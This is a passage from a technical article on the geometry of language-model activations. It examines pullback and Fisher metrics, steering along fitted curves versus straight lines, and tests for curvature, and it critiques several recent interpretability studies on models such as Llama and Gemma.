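The eigenvalues of ΣG, where G is the pullback metric, give a comparison of the two metrics that doesn't depend on the coordinates. Each eigenvalue is the squared pullback length of a step with Mahalanobis length 1 along the corresponding eigenvector. They would all be equal if the two metrics were proportional, but in the example above they are 100, 0.01, 1 and 0.0001.

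## Checking a metric by steering along its paths

A metric determines the shortest path between two activations, so an investigator can check the metric by moving an activation along that path and recording what the model predicts. The investigator picks a series of points on the path, called waypoints, replaces the model's activation with each one in turn, and runs the remaining layers. If the metric captures something the model uses, the predictions along the path should resemble those the model makes without intervention.

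Steering can distinguish two metrics only if their shortest paths differ. Every constant metric has straight lines as its shortest paths, so the test gives the same result for the identity, a single precision matrix and the causal inner product. If straight lines fail, a flat metric could still pass, because its shortest paths can look bent in the coordinates we use, as the chord did on the chart of r against θ.

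The test also suits some metrics better than others. The shortest paths of a density metric should keep to activations that the model normally produces, but those of the prediction metric can pass through predictions that the model rarely makes. Suppose the model gives all its probability to Monday at one end of a path and to Thursday at the other. The path with the shortest Fisher length moves probability directly from Monday to Thursday, so the two days are equally likely halfway along it. A path that passes through certainty about Tuesday and then Wednesday is three times as long.

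### A curve of activations and a curve of outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B with four addition tasks. The model has to name the day (49 prompts) or month (84 prompts) that comes some number of steps after another, the letter one or two places after a given letter (48 prompts), or the age of someone a few years older than Alice (909 prompts). They intervened at layer 28, with about three layers left, at the last token before the answer.

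The researchers fitted a curve to each task's activations in the first 64 principal components. They used a cubic spline (a smooth curve made of cubic pieces) that passes exactly through the average activation for each answer. For weekdays and months, the curve is a closed loop, and the angle of each average in the first two components determines its place on the loop. For letters and ages, the curve is open, and the researchers supplied the order of the averages.

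They fitted a second spline to the model's average output for each answer, using Hellinger distance, which is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that share no possible token. It is 0.79 between the earlier "He is my" and "She is my" predictions. Adding up tiny Hellinger steps along a path gives its Fisher length divided by about 2.8, so lengths along the output curve are Fisher lengths in different units.

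### What the path lengths measure

The first section gave the correlations between path lengths for weekdays and ages, and the table adds months and letters. Each figure is the correlation with distance along the output curve.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
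| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are approximately scaled copies of each other. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because unrelated paths can also correlate strongly. Suppose we draw two unrelated sets of 91 random points in 64 dimensions, with independent Gaussian coordinates, then number the points in each set and join them in order. Random points in that many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so the length of either path between two points is nearly proportional to the number of steps. Distances along the two paths therefore correlate at about 0.999, while straight-line distances in one set are almost uncorrelated with path distances in the other.

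The ages task has 91 answers, 64 dimensions and an order supplied by the researchers, so two unrelated sets of points would also give a correlation of 0.999. Refitting both curves with the ages in a shuffled order would show how much of the correlation comes from counting steps. The straight-line correlation of 0.36 suggests that nearby ages tend to have nearby activations, which is some evidence of real structure. The loops for weekdays and months are better evidence, because their order came from the activations.

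Wurgaft and colleagues also experimented with a small video model they trained on Mountain Car, a game in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The correlation was 0.996 along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines. However, they calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from the distances between an activation and the average activation at each position, so the two curves are closely related by construction. The predicted images are more convincing. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line made it blur and then jump to the end position. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind this work, explains that some straight paths cross the activation for a different position, and the car appears there.

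### Steering the language model

Wurgaft and colleagues took up to 50 pairs of answers per task and, using 16 prompts, steered from one answer's average activation to the other's through 50 waypoints. They scored each waypoint by the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ√(pq), between the output p and the nearest point q on the output curve, then added up the scores. A lower total means more natural outputs.

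The brackets give the average score per waypoint as a share of probability, to make the totals easier to interpret. An output would get that average score if it matched the nearest natural output except for putting this share of its probability on answers the natural output rules out.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 (1.4%) | 0.93 (3.7%) |
| Months | 0.36 (1.4%) | 1.09 (4.3%) |
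| Letters | 2.42 (9%) | 6.95 (24%) |
| Ages | 5.21 (19%) | 13.49 (42%) |

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changes to Tuesday and then Wednesday before Thursday. Along straight lines, probability jumps between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes get more probability than any single answer. This is good evidence that straight lines between these averages leave the region the model's activations normally occupy, and that leaving it changes the predictions.

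The curve succeeds partly because of how it was fitted. It passes through the average of the activations that come before the answer "Tuesday", so we should expect the model to output "Tuesday" there. The model's outputs between the averages are a better test of the curve. The weekday task tests this fairly well, because many waypoints fall between one day and the next. The ages task hardly tests it, because a path from 36 to 91 passes 54 other averages and has only 50 waypoints. A stronger test would leave Wednesday out when fitting the curve and then check whether the stretch between Tuesday and Thursday still produces "Wednesday".

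The score also does not detect jumps. If a path gave Monday's normal output at half of its waypoints and Thursday's at the other half, its total would be zero. A path that never left Monday would also score zero. Researchers therefore need to report the naturalness score together with the probability of the target answer at the end of the path and the share of intermediate answers that appear along the way.

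Curve steering replaces only the 64 components and keeps the rest of the prompt's own activation, while straight-line steering replaces the whole activation. This shouldn't matter for weekdays or letters, because the 49 weekday activations and the 48 letter activations each span fewer than 64 dimensions, so nothing lies outside the components. For months and ages, it could account for part of the difference in results.

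### Working backwards from the outputs

In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 target predictions along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would produce them. The search began on the straight line between the two averages and could change the first 32 principal components. They measured how closely the path followed the activation curve using R², which equals 1 for a perfect match. The R² was 0.77 for weekdays (0.42 for the straight line), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24).

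This result is meaningful for weekdays because the search was not forced towards the activation curve. It ran over 32 components, and the eight outcomes can constrain at most seven directions at each point. The search used information about the intermediate averages only through the output targets and the choice of components.

The recovery is still only partial, and the R² overstates it. They calculated R² only within the directions that contain 99% of the activation curve's variance, so a path could stray in other directions without lowering its score. On every task except weekdays, they also penalised paths whose vectors became much longer or shorter than those at the two ends, to keep the search out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". This suggests that activations far from the curve can also give the right predictions, in which case natural outputs alone don't determine the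 path.

Wurgaft and colleagues present the result as support for the pullback metric, but they took the search's targets from the output curve, which passes through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way to Thursday. They didn't search for shortest paths under the usual Fisher metric on all predictions. The path through Tuesday and Wednesday is shortest only if we measure length only along the output curve, which requires knowing the natural outputs beforehand.

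### Sheets that the model learns from its prompt

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to two dimensions by assigning ordinary nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the nodes of a 5-by-5 grid or a 9-by-9 cylinder. The prompt lists 2,048 words in the order a random walk visits them, and the model learns to predict neighbouring words. The researchers averaged the activations for each position and used the known position of each word to fit a smooth sheet through the averages.

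Distances along the activation and output sheets correlated at 0.99 for both the grid and the cylinder, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. Step counting may inflate these correlations too, because the researchers supplied the positions. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted position in that direction and left it nearly fixed in the other, which one-dimensional tasks can't show. Steering in a straight line again made the predicted position jump.

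A similar structure appeared in the weekday task with Llama 3.1 70B, with additions of up to 20 days. Larger additions made the model less certain, and the averages formed a stack of circles, one for each range of additions. Steering around a circle kept the days in order for the three ranges with the smallest additions, and the predictions became less certain from one range to the next.

A sheet can have intrinsic curvature, unlike the one-dimensional curves of the four main tasks. The grid's sheet looks like part of a sphere when plotted, because the random walk visits inner positions more often than outer ones. Straight lines failed on this sheet, but they also failed on the cylinder, which is intrinsically flat. Their failure therefore doesn't show whether a sheet is intrinsically curved or is flat but bends through activation space.

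### Learning the metric without class labels

Fitting these curves requires knowing the right answer to each prompt and whether the answers form a loop or a line. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* tries to do without this knowledge. It trains an encoder to turn each 4,096-dimensional activation into a short list with as many numbers as there are possible answers, so that distances between lists match Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. The metric is the pullback through this encoder, plus a small multiple of the identity. The researchers still have to choose the answer tokens, but they don't label any prompts.

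For each pair of answers, an optimiser starts with 50 waypoints on the straight line between them and moves the waypoints to shorten the path under this metric. The table compares the resulting path with a straight line and a labelled spline, both of which change only 64 components. Lower scores are better, and they can only be compared within this table. The last column gives the share of intermediate answers that became the model's top prediction somewhere along the learned path.

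| Task | Straight line | Labelled spline | Learned metric | Intermediate answers visited, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 63% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 50% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 28% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 14% |

The labelled spline has no consistent advantage over the straight line here, which appears to contradict Wurgaft and colleagues. However, steering along either path had little effect on the model. At the end of the path, the target answer had a probability of only 0.05 to 0.14, depending on the task. This makes the comparison a weak test of the spline, though it shows that the spline's advantage may depend on the setup.

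The learned metric's advantage on weekdays and months may come from replacing the whole activation rather than from the metric itself, since the other two paths leave everything outside the 64 components unchanged. When the researchers trained encoders on the 64 components, 15 for weekdays and seven for months, the results were indistinguishable from straight-line steering. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* lists as future work a comparison with a straight line that also replaces the whole activation. *FishBack*'s Euclidean ablation is a good model for this comparison because it changed only the metric.

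For weekdays, the researchers also calculated the exact pullback metric through the remaining layers. Its paths differed from the learned ones by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between endpoints, and the scores were the same. They take this as evidence that the encoder is a good substitute for the exact metric. But the two sets of paths would also agree if neither moved far from the straight line where both searches began. The same missing comparison would help distinguish these explanations.

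On letters and ages, the learned metric gave less natural outputs than the straight line. The paper suggests that the encoder's geometry becomes inaccurate when there are many possible answers. The metric may instead be working as designed, in which case a more accurate encoder wouldn't help. The encoder learns direct Hellinger distances between outputs, and the direct route from one age to another mixes the two without passing through the ages between them. The last column fits this explanation, since the share of intermediate answers visited falls as the number of answers grows.

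The paper also says that the encoder compresses directions off the activation manifold, which makes steps along them short under its metric. This conflicts with its claim that such steps are long. Keeping a path near natural activations would require an additional term, such as a density penalty.

### Steering a model's estimate of a mean

The addition tasks have discrete answers, but *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies a continuous quantity in Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts are lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999 drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matches that distribution, so its outputs show what mean and spread it has inferred.

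For means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the average last-layer activations formed a curve. The goal was then to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. Adding a multiple of the difference between the averages for 300 and 700 shifted the mean but also made the predicted distribution much wider. Moving along a spline through the averages shifted the mean and largely preserved the spread. An independent reproduction on the same model found the same contrast.

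The widening is a clear side effect, but it may come more from the softmax than from how the model represents a mean. At the last layer, only a normalisation step and the softmax remain. If we ignore the normalisation, a straight line there is the primal line described earlier, and its midpoint is the geometric mean of the two predictions, rescaled to sum to one. For two exact normal distributions with means 300 and 700 and standard deviation 100, that midpoint is a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, so straight-line steering would cause no widening.

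A likely cause of the widening is that the model gives numbers far from the mean more probability than a normal distribution does. The geometric mean would then leave too much probability near 300 and 700. The normalisation can't explain the widening, because it lengthens the shortened vector at the midpoint, which sharpens the prediction.

The model also makes wide predictions without any intervention when the evidence changes. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the mean of the numbers from 300 to 700 partway through a prompt, the model's predicted mean moved quickly, but its predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to recover. Straight-line steering therefore produces predictions outside the set with a standard deviation of 100, but they may still be within the set of all predictions the model makes. An investigator has to say which set counts as natural before scoring a path.

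They also steered with a family of linear probes, one for each mean, gradually changing the direction along the way. This kept the spread roughly constant only for means between about 300 and 500. The reproduction again found the same pattern, with the spread steady over part of the range, but it could not match the reported accuracy of interpolating between probes, even with the original code. This mismatch doesn't affect the steering results, but it weakens the claim that interpolation can reliably supply probes for untested means.

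When Sarfati and colleagues varied both the mean and the spread, they could not reconstruct the resulting sheet by adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread. The reproduction confirmed this. This failure shows that the two quantities interact in the activations, but it isn't evidence of intrinsic curvature, because the same can happen on a flat surface. For example, the position of a point at distance r and angle θ in a flat plane isn't the sum of one term for r and another for θ.

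### Simpler paths that could do as well

Straight lines are a weak baseline because they can fail for several reasons, one of which is that points along the line can be shorter vectors than the endpoints. The midpoint between two vectors of equal length is 13% shorter than either if they are 60 degrees apart, and 29% shorter if they are 90 degrees apart. This matters in the middle of a transformer because the remaining layers add their updates to the residual stream without first restoring its length, so the updates have more relative weight when the vector is shorter.

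A natural comparison is therefore a path that follows the straight line's directions but rescales each waypoint to a length between those of the endpoints. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* restores length in a similar way after changing direction. If this path did as well as the spline in the addition tasks, the results would support preserving length but not following the fitted curve. Preserving length can't explain the results of Sarfati and colleagues, because the final normalisation discards length, so the rescaled path and the straight line produce the same predictions.

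Another alternative path connects the class averages with straight lines instead of a smooth spline, going from Monday's average to Tuesday's, then to Wednesday's and Thursday's. It passes through the same averages as the spline, so it should produce the same order of answers. If its outputs between the averages were also as natural as the spline's, the evidence would favour staying close to known activations, but it wouldn't favour the spline or the density metric that Wurgaft and colleagues offer to explain it.

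Steering at a late layer also makes agreement between activations and outputs easier to find. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 so that the model would have finished computing the concept, and Sarfati and colleagues steered at the last layer. Activations close to the output have to differ in ways that produce different predictions. An activation curve many layers earlier could follow the order of the days and still have little effect on the answer. Repeating the steering test at several depths, with curves fitted on some prompts and tested on others, would show where in the network the curve begins to control the prediction.

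## Testing for curvature against a flat alternative

Steering can show that straight lines are the wrong paths through activation space, but this doesn't prove the space is curved, because straight lines can also be the wrong paths under a flat metric. To claim curvature, an investigator has to rule out every flat metric, including those that vary from place to place.

### Four hypotheses and a common test

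The simplest hypothesis is that the metric is a multiple of the identity. The second allows any constant matrix. The third lets the matrix vary from place to place but requires the metric to be flat, as for a plane in polar coordinates, and the fourth allows any metric. Each hypothesis includes the simpler ones, so a richer hypothesis always fits the data used for fitting at least as well. The comparison therefore has to use activations from documents not used for fitting.

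If a metric is supposed to describe predictions, an investigator can use KL divergence to compare the flat and curved hypotheses. The investigator takes short steps v from held-out activations h, runs the remaining layers to measure the actual KL divergence, and compares it with ½v'G(h)v under each hypothesis. These divergences can differ by orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to score the error in their logarithms.

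| Hypothesis | Metric to fit | What rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | cI, with a single number c | Equal-sized steps from one point change the prediction by different amounts |
| Constant | One matrix for all points | The same step changes the prediction by different amounts at different points |
| Varying but flat | J'J, from a trained map with as many outputs as inputs | A map with extra outputs predicts held-out KL better |
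| Curved | J'J, from a trained map with extra outputs | Nothing here, but it is unnecessary if the extra outputs don't help |

The number of outputs matters because a map into a larger Euclidean space can reproduce a curved metric. For example, taking the square roots of the probabilities of three tokens places the two-dimensional set of predictions on a sphere in three dimensions. An investigator can therefore train the same network with and without extra outputs. The case for curvature is good only if the extra outputs reduce the held-out error by more than the variation between training runs. It would be sensible to test the procedure first on the plane in polar coordinates and on a sphere, since their curvatures are known.

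The steps should be short even if the activations come from a wide region, because ½v'Gv is inaccurate for long steps whether or not the space is curved. For example, if a model splits its probability equally between two tokens and its prediction then moves a Fisher distance of 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.131, about 4% more than the 0.125 that ½v'Gv gives. Predictions over two tokens form a one-dimensional space, which has no intrinsic curvature, so curvature can't cause any of this error.

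The evidence already rules out the two simplest hypotheses for the prediction metric G. Transformer predictions respond far more to steps along the leading eigenvectors of G than to other steps of equal size, so G is not the identity. It is not a constant matrix either, because under the softmax formula the squared length of the same step can be dozens of times smaller when the model is confident. The remaining question is whether this varying metric is flat or curved.

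### Why the layers in between can't add curvature

As the first section explained, pulling Euclidean distance back through a map F gives a flat metric if the two spaces have the same dimension and the Jacobian J is invertible. The same is true if the later layer has any other flat metric H. Some coordinates ψ turn H into the identity, which means that H = K'K, where K is the Jacobian of ψ. The pullback metric is

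J'HJ = J'K'KJ = (KJ)'(KJ).

By the chain rule, KJ is the Jacobian of the map from h to ψ(F(h)). Using ψ(F(h)) as coordinates for the earlier layer therefore turns the pullback metric into the identity.

For example, let F(x, y) = (x, y + x²), with Euclidean distance downstream. The pullback metric has rows (1 + 4x², 2x) and (2x, 1). At x = 0 it is the identity. At x = 1 its eigenvalues are about 5.8 and 0.17, so a unit step in one direction has about 34 times the squared length of a unit step in another. The metric is flat even though it varies with both direction and position.

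The same reasoning applies when H is curved. A pullback metric gives every path the length of its image in the later layer, so circles and triangles keep their measurements, and curvature depends only on those. For the vocabulary "friend", "father" and "mother", the final layer has a curvature of 1/4, so the earlier layer with coordinates a and b must have the same curvature, even though the layers in between made its metric much more uneven.

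So where the map is invertible, the curvature of a next-token prediction metric comes from the softmax and the arrangement of the unembedding vectors. The middle layers determine which activations lead to which predictions, but they don't create or remove curvature. If investigators estimate different curvatures at corresponding points in two layers, with the same prompt and readout, either the map between the layers is not invertible or an estimate is wrong.

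### Exceptions

Normalisation is one exception, because it can produce curvature even when the downstream metric is flat. RMSNorm discards a vector's length, so it maps every point on a ray from the origin to the same output. In three dimensions, pulling the Euclidean metric back through h → h/|h| gives steps along a ray zero length and every other step the length of its projection onto the unit sphere, which is curved.

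Normalisation within a transformer block may not be a problem, because the block adds its update to the unnormalised residual stream, so the map across the whole block can still be invertible. No residual connection bypasses the final normalisation, just before the unembedding vectors, so in a model that ends with RMSNorm all context vectors lie on an ellipsoid with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The residual-stream layers inherit the curvature of this ellipsoid, which can differ from that of the full space.

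Near-zero singular values are another exception. (The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions.) Consider

F(x, y, z) = (x, y, ½(x² + y²) + εz),

again with Euclidean distance downstream. The map sends the plane z = 0 onto a bowl, and it is invertible as long as ε isn't zero, so the pullback metric on all three dimensions is flat. But take ε = 0.001 and look for the shortest path from (−1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0). Its image is a straight line across the top of the bowl, and reaching the middle of that line requires z = 500. If the model's activations never have z outside the range from −1 to 1, this path is useless, and the part of the space that the model uses behaves like the curved bowl. This case is realistic, because the eigenvalues of G in GPT-2 Small fall by more than six orders of magnitude.

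Adding metrics can also create curvature. The identity metric and its pullback through (x, y) → (x, y + xy) are both flat near the origin, but their sum has a curvature of −1/8 there. The metric for a continuation of several tokens is a sum of this kind. The middle layers could therefore affect its curvature, so testing those layers for curvature is most worthwhile when the readout includes later tokens.

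### Calculating curvature at the final layer

Estimating curvature in a middle layer requires second derivatives of a noisy matrix, but at the final layer we can calculate it from the model's prediction. The metric H there is the matrix of second derivatives of A(λ), so the curvature depends only on H and the third derivatives of A, which are averages over the vocabulary.

Curvature in more than two dimensions depends on which pair of directions we choose. For directions u and v, let f(y) = u'(γ(y) − φ) and g(y) = v'(γ(y) − φ), which are the logit changes of token y relative to their average. Choose u and v so that f and g are uncorrelated and have variance 1 when tokens come from the model's prediction. Now find the best linear approximations to fg, f² and g² from the centred unembedding vectors γ(y) − φ, weighting each token by its probability, and write them as m, s and t. The curvature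 in the plane of u and v is

¼(E[m²] − E[st]).

With three tokens in two dimensions, the approximations are exact apart from a constant. The bracketed expression is then 1, so the curvature is 1/4, that of a sphere of radius 2. With four tokens in a square, the softmax splits into two independent choices. In that case m is zero and s and t are uncorrelated, so the curvature is zero.

The curvature can also be much larger than 1/4. For four tokens at the corners of a regular tetrahedron and a fifth at its centre, the curvature is 0.31 if all five are equally likely, and 6.25 if the central token has a probability of 0.96 and the others have 0.01 each. For a real model, investigators can calculate the curvature for the steering directions and prompts they are studying. The formula applies to the full space of context vectors, and it needs a further correction for the bending of the normalisation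 ellipsoid.

### When a curved metric is effectively flat

A curved metric can be so close to a flat one that the difference has no practical effect. We can call a region effectively flat if some flat metric gives the length of every short step in it to within a given tolerance. On a sphere of curvature K, a circle of small radius r is shorter than a flat circle of the same radius by a fraction of about Kr²/6. The table gives exact values.

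| Fisher radius | Approximate KL from the centre | Shortfall at curvature 1/4 | Shortfall at curvature 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4% | 76% |

At a curvature of 1/4 and a radius of 0.5, the circle is about 1% shorter than in flat space, and short steps along it have about 2% less KL than a flat metric predicts. By comparison, replacing G with the identity in *FishBack*'s tests raised the off-target KL in GPT-2 Small by 30%. Anyone steering within this region can safely ignore curvature of this size and would do better to focus on modeling the anisotropy accurately.

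Moving between distinct concepts can cover much larger distances. The Fisher distance from near-certainty about one token to near-certainty about another is about 3, and at that radius a curvature of 1/4 makes a circle's circumference about a third shorter than in flat space. The same metric can therefore be effectively flat over a small adjustment but clearly curved over the distance needed to change the answer.

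### Loops through feature planes in Gemma 2

We can also detect curvature by carrying an arrow around a closed loop, turning it as little as possible. In flat space, the arrow returns pointing in its original direction. If we carry it around the triangle with three right angles on the unit sphere, it returns rotated by 90 degrees. This rotation is the holonomy of the loop, and for a small loop on a surface it equals the curvature multiplied by the enclosed area.

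Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) developed a measure of this kind for neural networks in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*. They prove that, after the activations are rescaled to have identity covariance, the measure doesn't depend on affine changes of coordinates and is zero for affine maps. Networks that look almost identical under a standard similarity measure can differ in holonomy.

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, applied the idea to Gemma 2 2B, hypothesizing that holonomy would be larger in planes that carry meaning. Richards preregistered the hypothesis, the analysis and the criteria for a verdict before looking at the measurements.

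Richards recorded the activation after layer 12 at the 64th token of each of 390 Wikipedia passages, and constructed three planes at each activation. The active-feature plane contains the directions of two active sparse autoencoder features, chosen as the most strongly active usable pair. The mixed-feature plane pairs an active feature with an inactive one, and the random plane contains two random directions. Richards measured each plane at two set magnitudes of the activation's component within it, which gives 2,340 measurements.

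For each measurement, Richards drew a circle in the plane with a radius of 0.6% of the activation's length. At points around the circle, the Jacobian of the map from layer 12 to layer 13 turns the plane's two directions into two vectors in layer 13's space. Richards carried a pair of directions from one point to the next by projecting them onto the next pair of vectors, then divided the rotation after a full circuit by the enclosed area.

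If the loops measure curvature, the rotation should grow with the square of the radius. Richards checked this on eight loops at half, once and twice the usual radius, and the exponents ranged from 1.989 to 2.005. This is good evidence that the loops measure local curvature of some kind, although all eight came from only four activations.

In the main result, active-feature planes had about 26% less holonomy than mixed-feature planes, although the prediction was that they would have more. The difference was 0.294 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 0.149 to 0.440. This interval excludes the predicted increase, but it includes reductions smaller than the 25% that Richards had set as the smallest change that would matter.

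### What the loops can detect

Layers 12 and 13 both have 2,304 dimensions, and Richards uses Euclidean distance in layer 13. The pullback metric on the whole of layer 12 is therefore flat wherever the Jacobian is invertible. We can see this in the transport rule itself. If we carried all 2,304 directions around the loop using the full Jacobians, each step would apply the current Jacobian and then the inverse of the next one. The product around the loop would be

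(Jₙ⁻¹Jₙ₋₁)(Jₙ₋₁⁻¹Jₙ₋₂)…(J₁⁻¹J₀) = Jₙ⁻¹J₀.

Since the loop ends where it began, Jₙ equals J₀ and the product is the identity. There is no rotation, whatever the network computes.

With only two directions, this cancellation fails because each projection discards the part of a vector that sticks out of the next plane. The procedure then measures the curvature of the two-dimensional surface that the network makes from the flat plane. In the earlier bowl example with ε = 1, the metric on the three-dimensional space is flat, but the plane z = 0 has a curvature of 1 at the origin. A small loop there would also pass the radius check.

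Richards nearly makes this point, describing the transport as "extrinsic pullback" and the result as dependent on the readout rather than an intrinsic property of activation space alone. The paper also treats nonzero holonomy as a signature of local curvature. Nonzero holonomy does show that the surface is curved, but not that the whole space is. The experiment is better understood as measuring how layer 13 bends particular planes, though it would miss some bending, because a layer that rolled a plane into a cylinder would produce no holonomy.

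Richards's method of extracting the angle may also affect the comparison. The formula takes half the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of the transport matrix, which equals the rotation only if the plane's two directions are perpendicular and equally long under the pullback metric. With a metric of diag(4, 1), a small true rotation gives an angle 1.25 times too large, and the transport matrix also appears to contain shear, a distortion that changes angles. Mixed-feature planes would therefore score higher if layer 13 stretched their two directions more unequally. Converting the matrix to coordinates in which the metric is the identity before reading off the angle would remove this problem.

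Richards' own follow-up checks found that differences in the transport matrix's distance from the identity matrix explained 40% of the variation in the holonomy gap. Some of this association is expected, because a larger rotation also increases that distance. The part attributable to shear explained 14%, and its robust interval included zero.

Other differences between the planes make the result hard to attribute to meaning. Setting the magnitudes required moving the loops' centres away from the real activations, by a median of 10.6 loop radii for active-feature planes and 13.9 for mixed-feature ones. The difference in displacement explained less than 1% of the variation in the gap, but the loops may still surround activations that the model never produces. The active-feature planes also contain the most strongly active pair, while the mixed-feature planes contain a direction that the model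 isn't using at that point. Richards proposes comparing the strongest pair with other pairs of active features, to keep the number of active features the same.

### A bent path in a flat space

Several papers describe the path a token's residual-stream vector takes from layer to layer. This path can bend whether or not the space is curved. A circular path in a flat plane bends constantly, while someone walking along the equator of a sphere never turns left or right.

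*Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) measures how sharply these paths bend in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. It uses the metric U'U, where the rows of U are the unembedding vectors, so the distance between two activations is the Euclidean distance between their logits. If the unembedding vectors average to zero, U'U equals the number of tokens times the dual of the causal inner product. Because U'U is the same at every point, the space is flat by construction, and the experiment cannot test whether it is curved. Manson lists intrinsic curvature as a topic for future work.

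The experiment used 20 sets of prompts, each with a neutral version and four versions with a moderate or strong emotional, moral or similar charge. For example, one set changed "repeatedly" in "practice your delivery repeatedly" to "nervously" or "desperately". In Llama, the average bending was 0.0743 for neutral prompts and at most 0.0750 for charged ones, a difference of less than 1%. The average absolute change from the neutral prompt was larger for strong positive versions than for moderate positive ones (p = 0.006). The same comparison was not significant for negative versions, and neither comparison was significant in Gemma. Manson did not test synonym swaps, scrambled prompts or random weights, so the changes could come from replacing a word rather than from the new word's charge.

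The comparison between models depends on the scale of their activations, because the bending of a path has units of one over length. Doubling every activation halves the bending without changing the path's shape. Llama's average bending is about 2,000 times Gemma's, which Manson interprets as weak bending in Gemma. But the changes in step length are about 500 times larger in Gemma, so a difference in scale could explain much of the gap. Scale could also explain why paths with longer steps bend less in Manson's data, because the formula gives a smaller value for the same turning angle when the steps are longer. The turning angle itself doesn't depend on scale.

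*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* uses turning angles, measured with the Euclidean metric, and the ratio of a path's length to the straight-line distance between its ends. Its null model keeps the length of every step and randomises the directions. In 12-layer BERT, 25 of 1,100 angles were below 80 degrees and 20 were above 100, while the null model produced no angles in either range. The length ratio was 5.29, compared with 3.42 for the null model. When the test used separate sentences, the ratio was above its null value in twelve of thirteen models, all except the small DeBERTaV3.

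These results reject the hypothesis that successive layers move a token in unrelated random directions, but they don't rule out a flat space, because the random paths in the null model also lie in flat space. The count of unusual angles is an especially poor test for curvature. It includes angles below 80 degrees as well as those above 100, so a perfectly straight path, whose angles are all zero, would get the highest possible count. A high length ratio means that later steps partly cancel earlier ones, which can happen on a straight line if the path goes back and forth. The paper acknowledges that it can't observe the curvature of the space directly and treats these measures as proxies.

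In another experiment, the researchers compared the path of "bank" in "They went to the river bank yesterday" with its path after they removed "river" or "yesterday". Removing "river" changed the path more. They liken this to the sun bending starlight, but a bent path doesn't require curved space. In Newton's physics, space is flat and the force of gravity bends a comet's path around the sun. Removing "yesterday" is also a weak control, because "river" comes right before "bank", so removing "river" also changes the position of "bank". A fairer comparison would be to remove an adjective that doesn't indicate which kind of bank is meant.

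Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested whether residual-stream vectors move in a straight line towards their final positions. They collected the final vectors for 1,024 contexts in each of six models. At each layer, they counted each vector's competitors, meaning the final vectors from other contexts that were closer to it than its own final vector was. They prove that the set of competitors could only lose members if the vector moved straight towards its final position. Under cosine distance, new competitors kept entering in all six models even as the total fell, so at least some paths were not straight. The test needs no random null model, but it does not show whether the space itself is curved.

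### Evidence from both sides of a blank

In *Text Has Curvature*, Grover, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test the flat hypothesis that the words to the left and right of a missing word contribute independent evidence about it. Under this hypothesis, the log odds between any two candidate words are the sum of a left-context term and a right-context term. They give DistilRoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, varying numbers of words on each side and check whether adding a word on the right changes the log odds by the same amount before and after adding a word on the left. They also multiply the one-sided predictions together, correct for the prediction with no context, and measure the KL divergence from the model's actual prediction.

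In 1,000 blanks from each of two text collections, natural text departed further from this hypothesis than text whose right-hand context the researchers had swapped or shuffled. This is good evidence that the contexts to the left and right of a blank interact in coherent text. Grover and colleagues use the result to decide which passages to keep in a long prompt. Adding their signal to a keyword search raised the score on one question-answering test from 28.1 to 38.4, though they used only 50 examples.

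These tests use the model's predictions and the amount of visible text, so they don't measure the geometry of its activations. They also can't settle whether the space of predictions is curved. The flat hypothesis requires four predictions, made with no added word, a word added on one side, a word added on the other, and both, to form a parallelogram in log-odds coordinates. But four points in a flat plane don't have to form a parallelogram, and four predictions over "friend", "father" and "mother" can form one in log-odds coordinates even though the Fisher metric there has a curvature of 1/4.

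## Comparing the geometry across tasks and contexts

The tests so far describe the geometry for one set of prompts at a time. If the same words appear in a different task, three kinds of change are possible. In a movement, their activations shift to another part of the space, but the metric at each point stays the same. In a rearrangement, the activations change position relative to each other, so the nearest neighbour of "January" might be "December" in one task and "July" in another. In a metric change, the same activation has a different matrix G in the two tasks, so the same small step from it changes the prediction by a different amount.

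In a transformer, the metric G at a given activation can change with context because G depends on the Jacobian of the later layers, where attention combines the activation with information from other positions. Suppose the vocabulary is "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", and an earlier activation (x, y) sets the log odds of gender with x and of language with y. The later layers double x in context A and y in context B. At (0, 0), the prediction is the same in both contexts, with all four tokens equally likely, but G is diag(1, 0.25) in context A and diag(0.25, 1) in context B.

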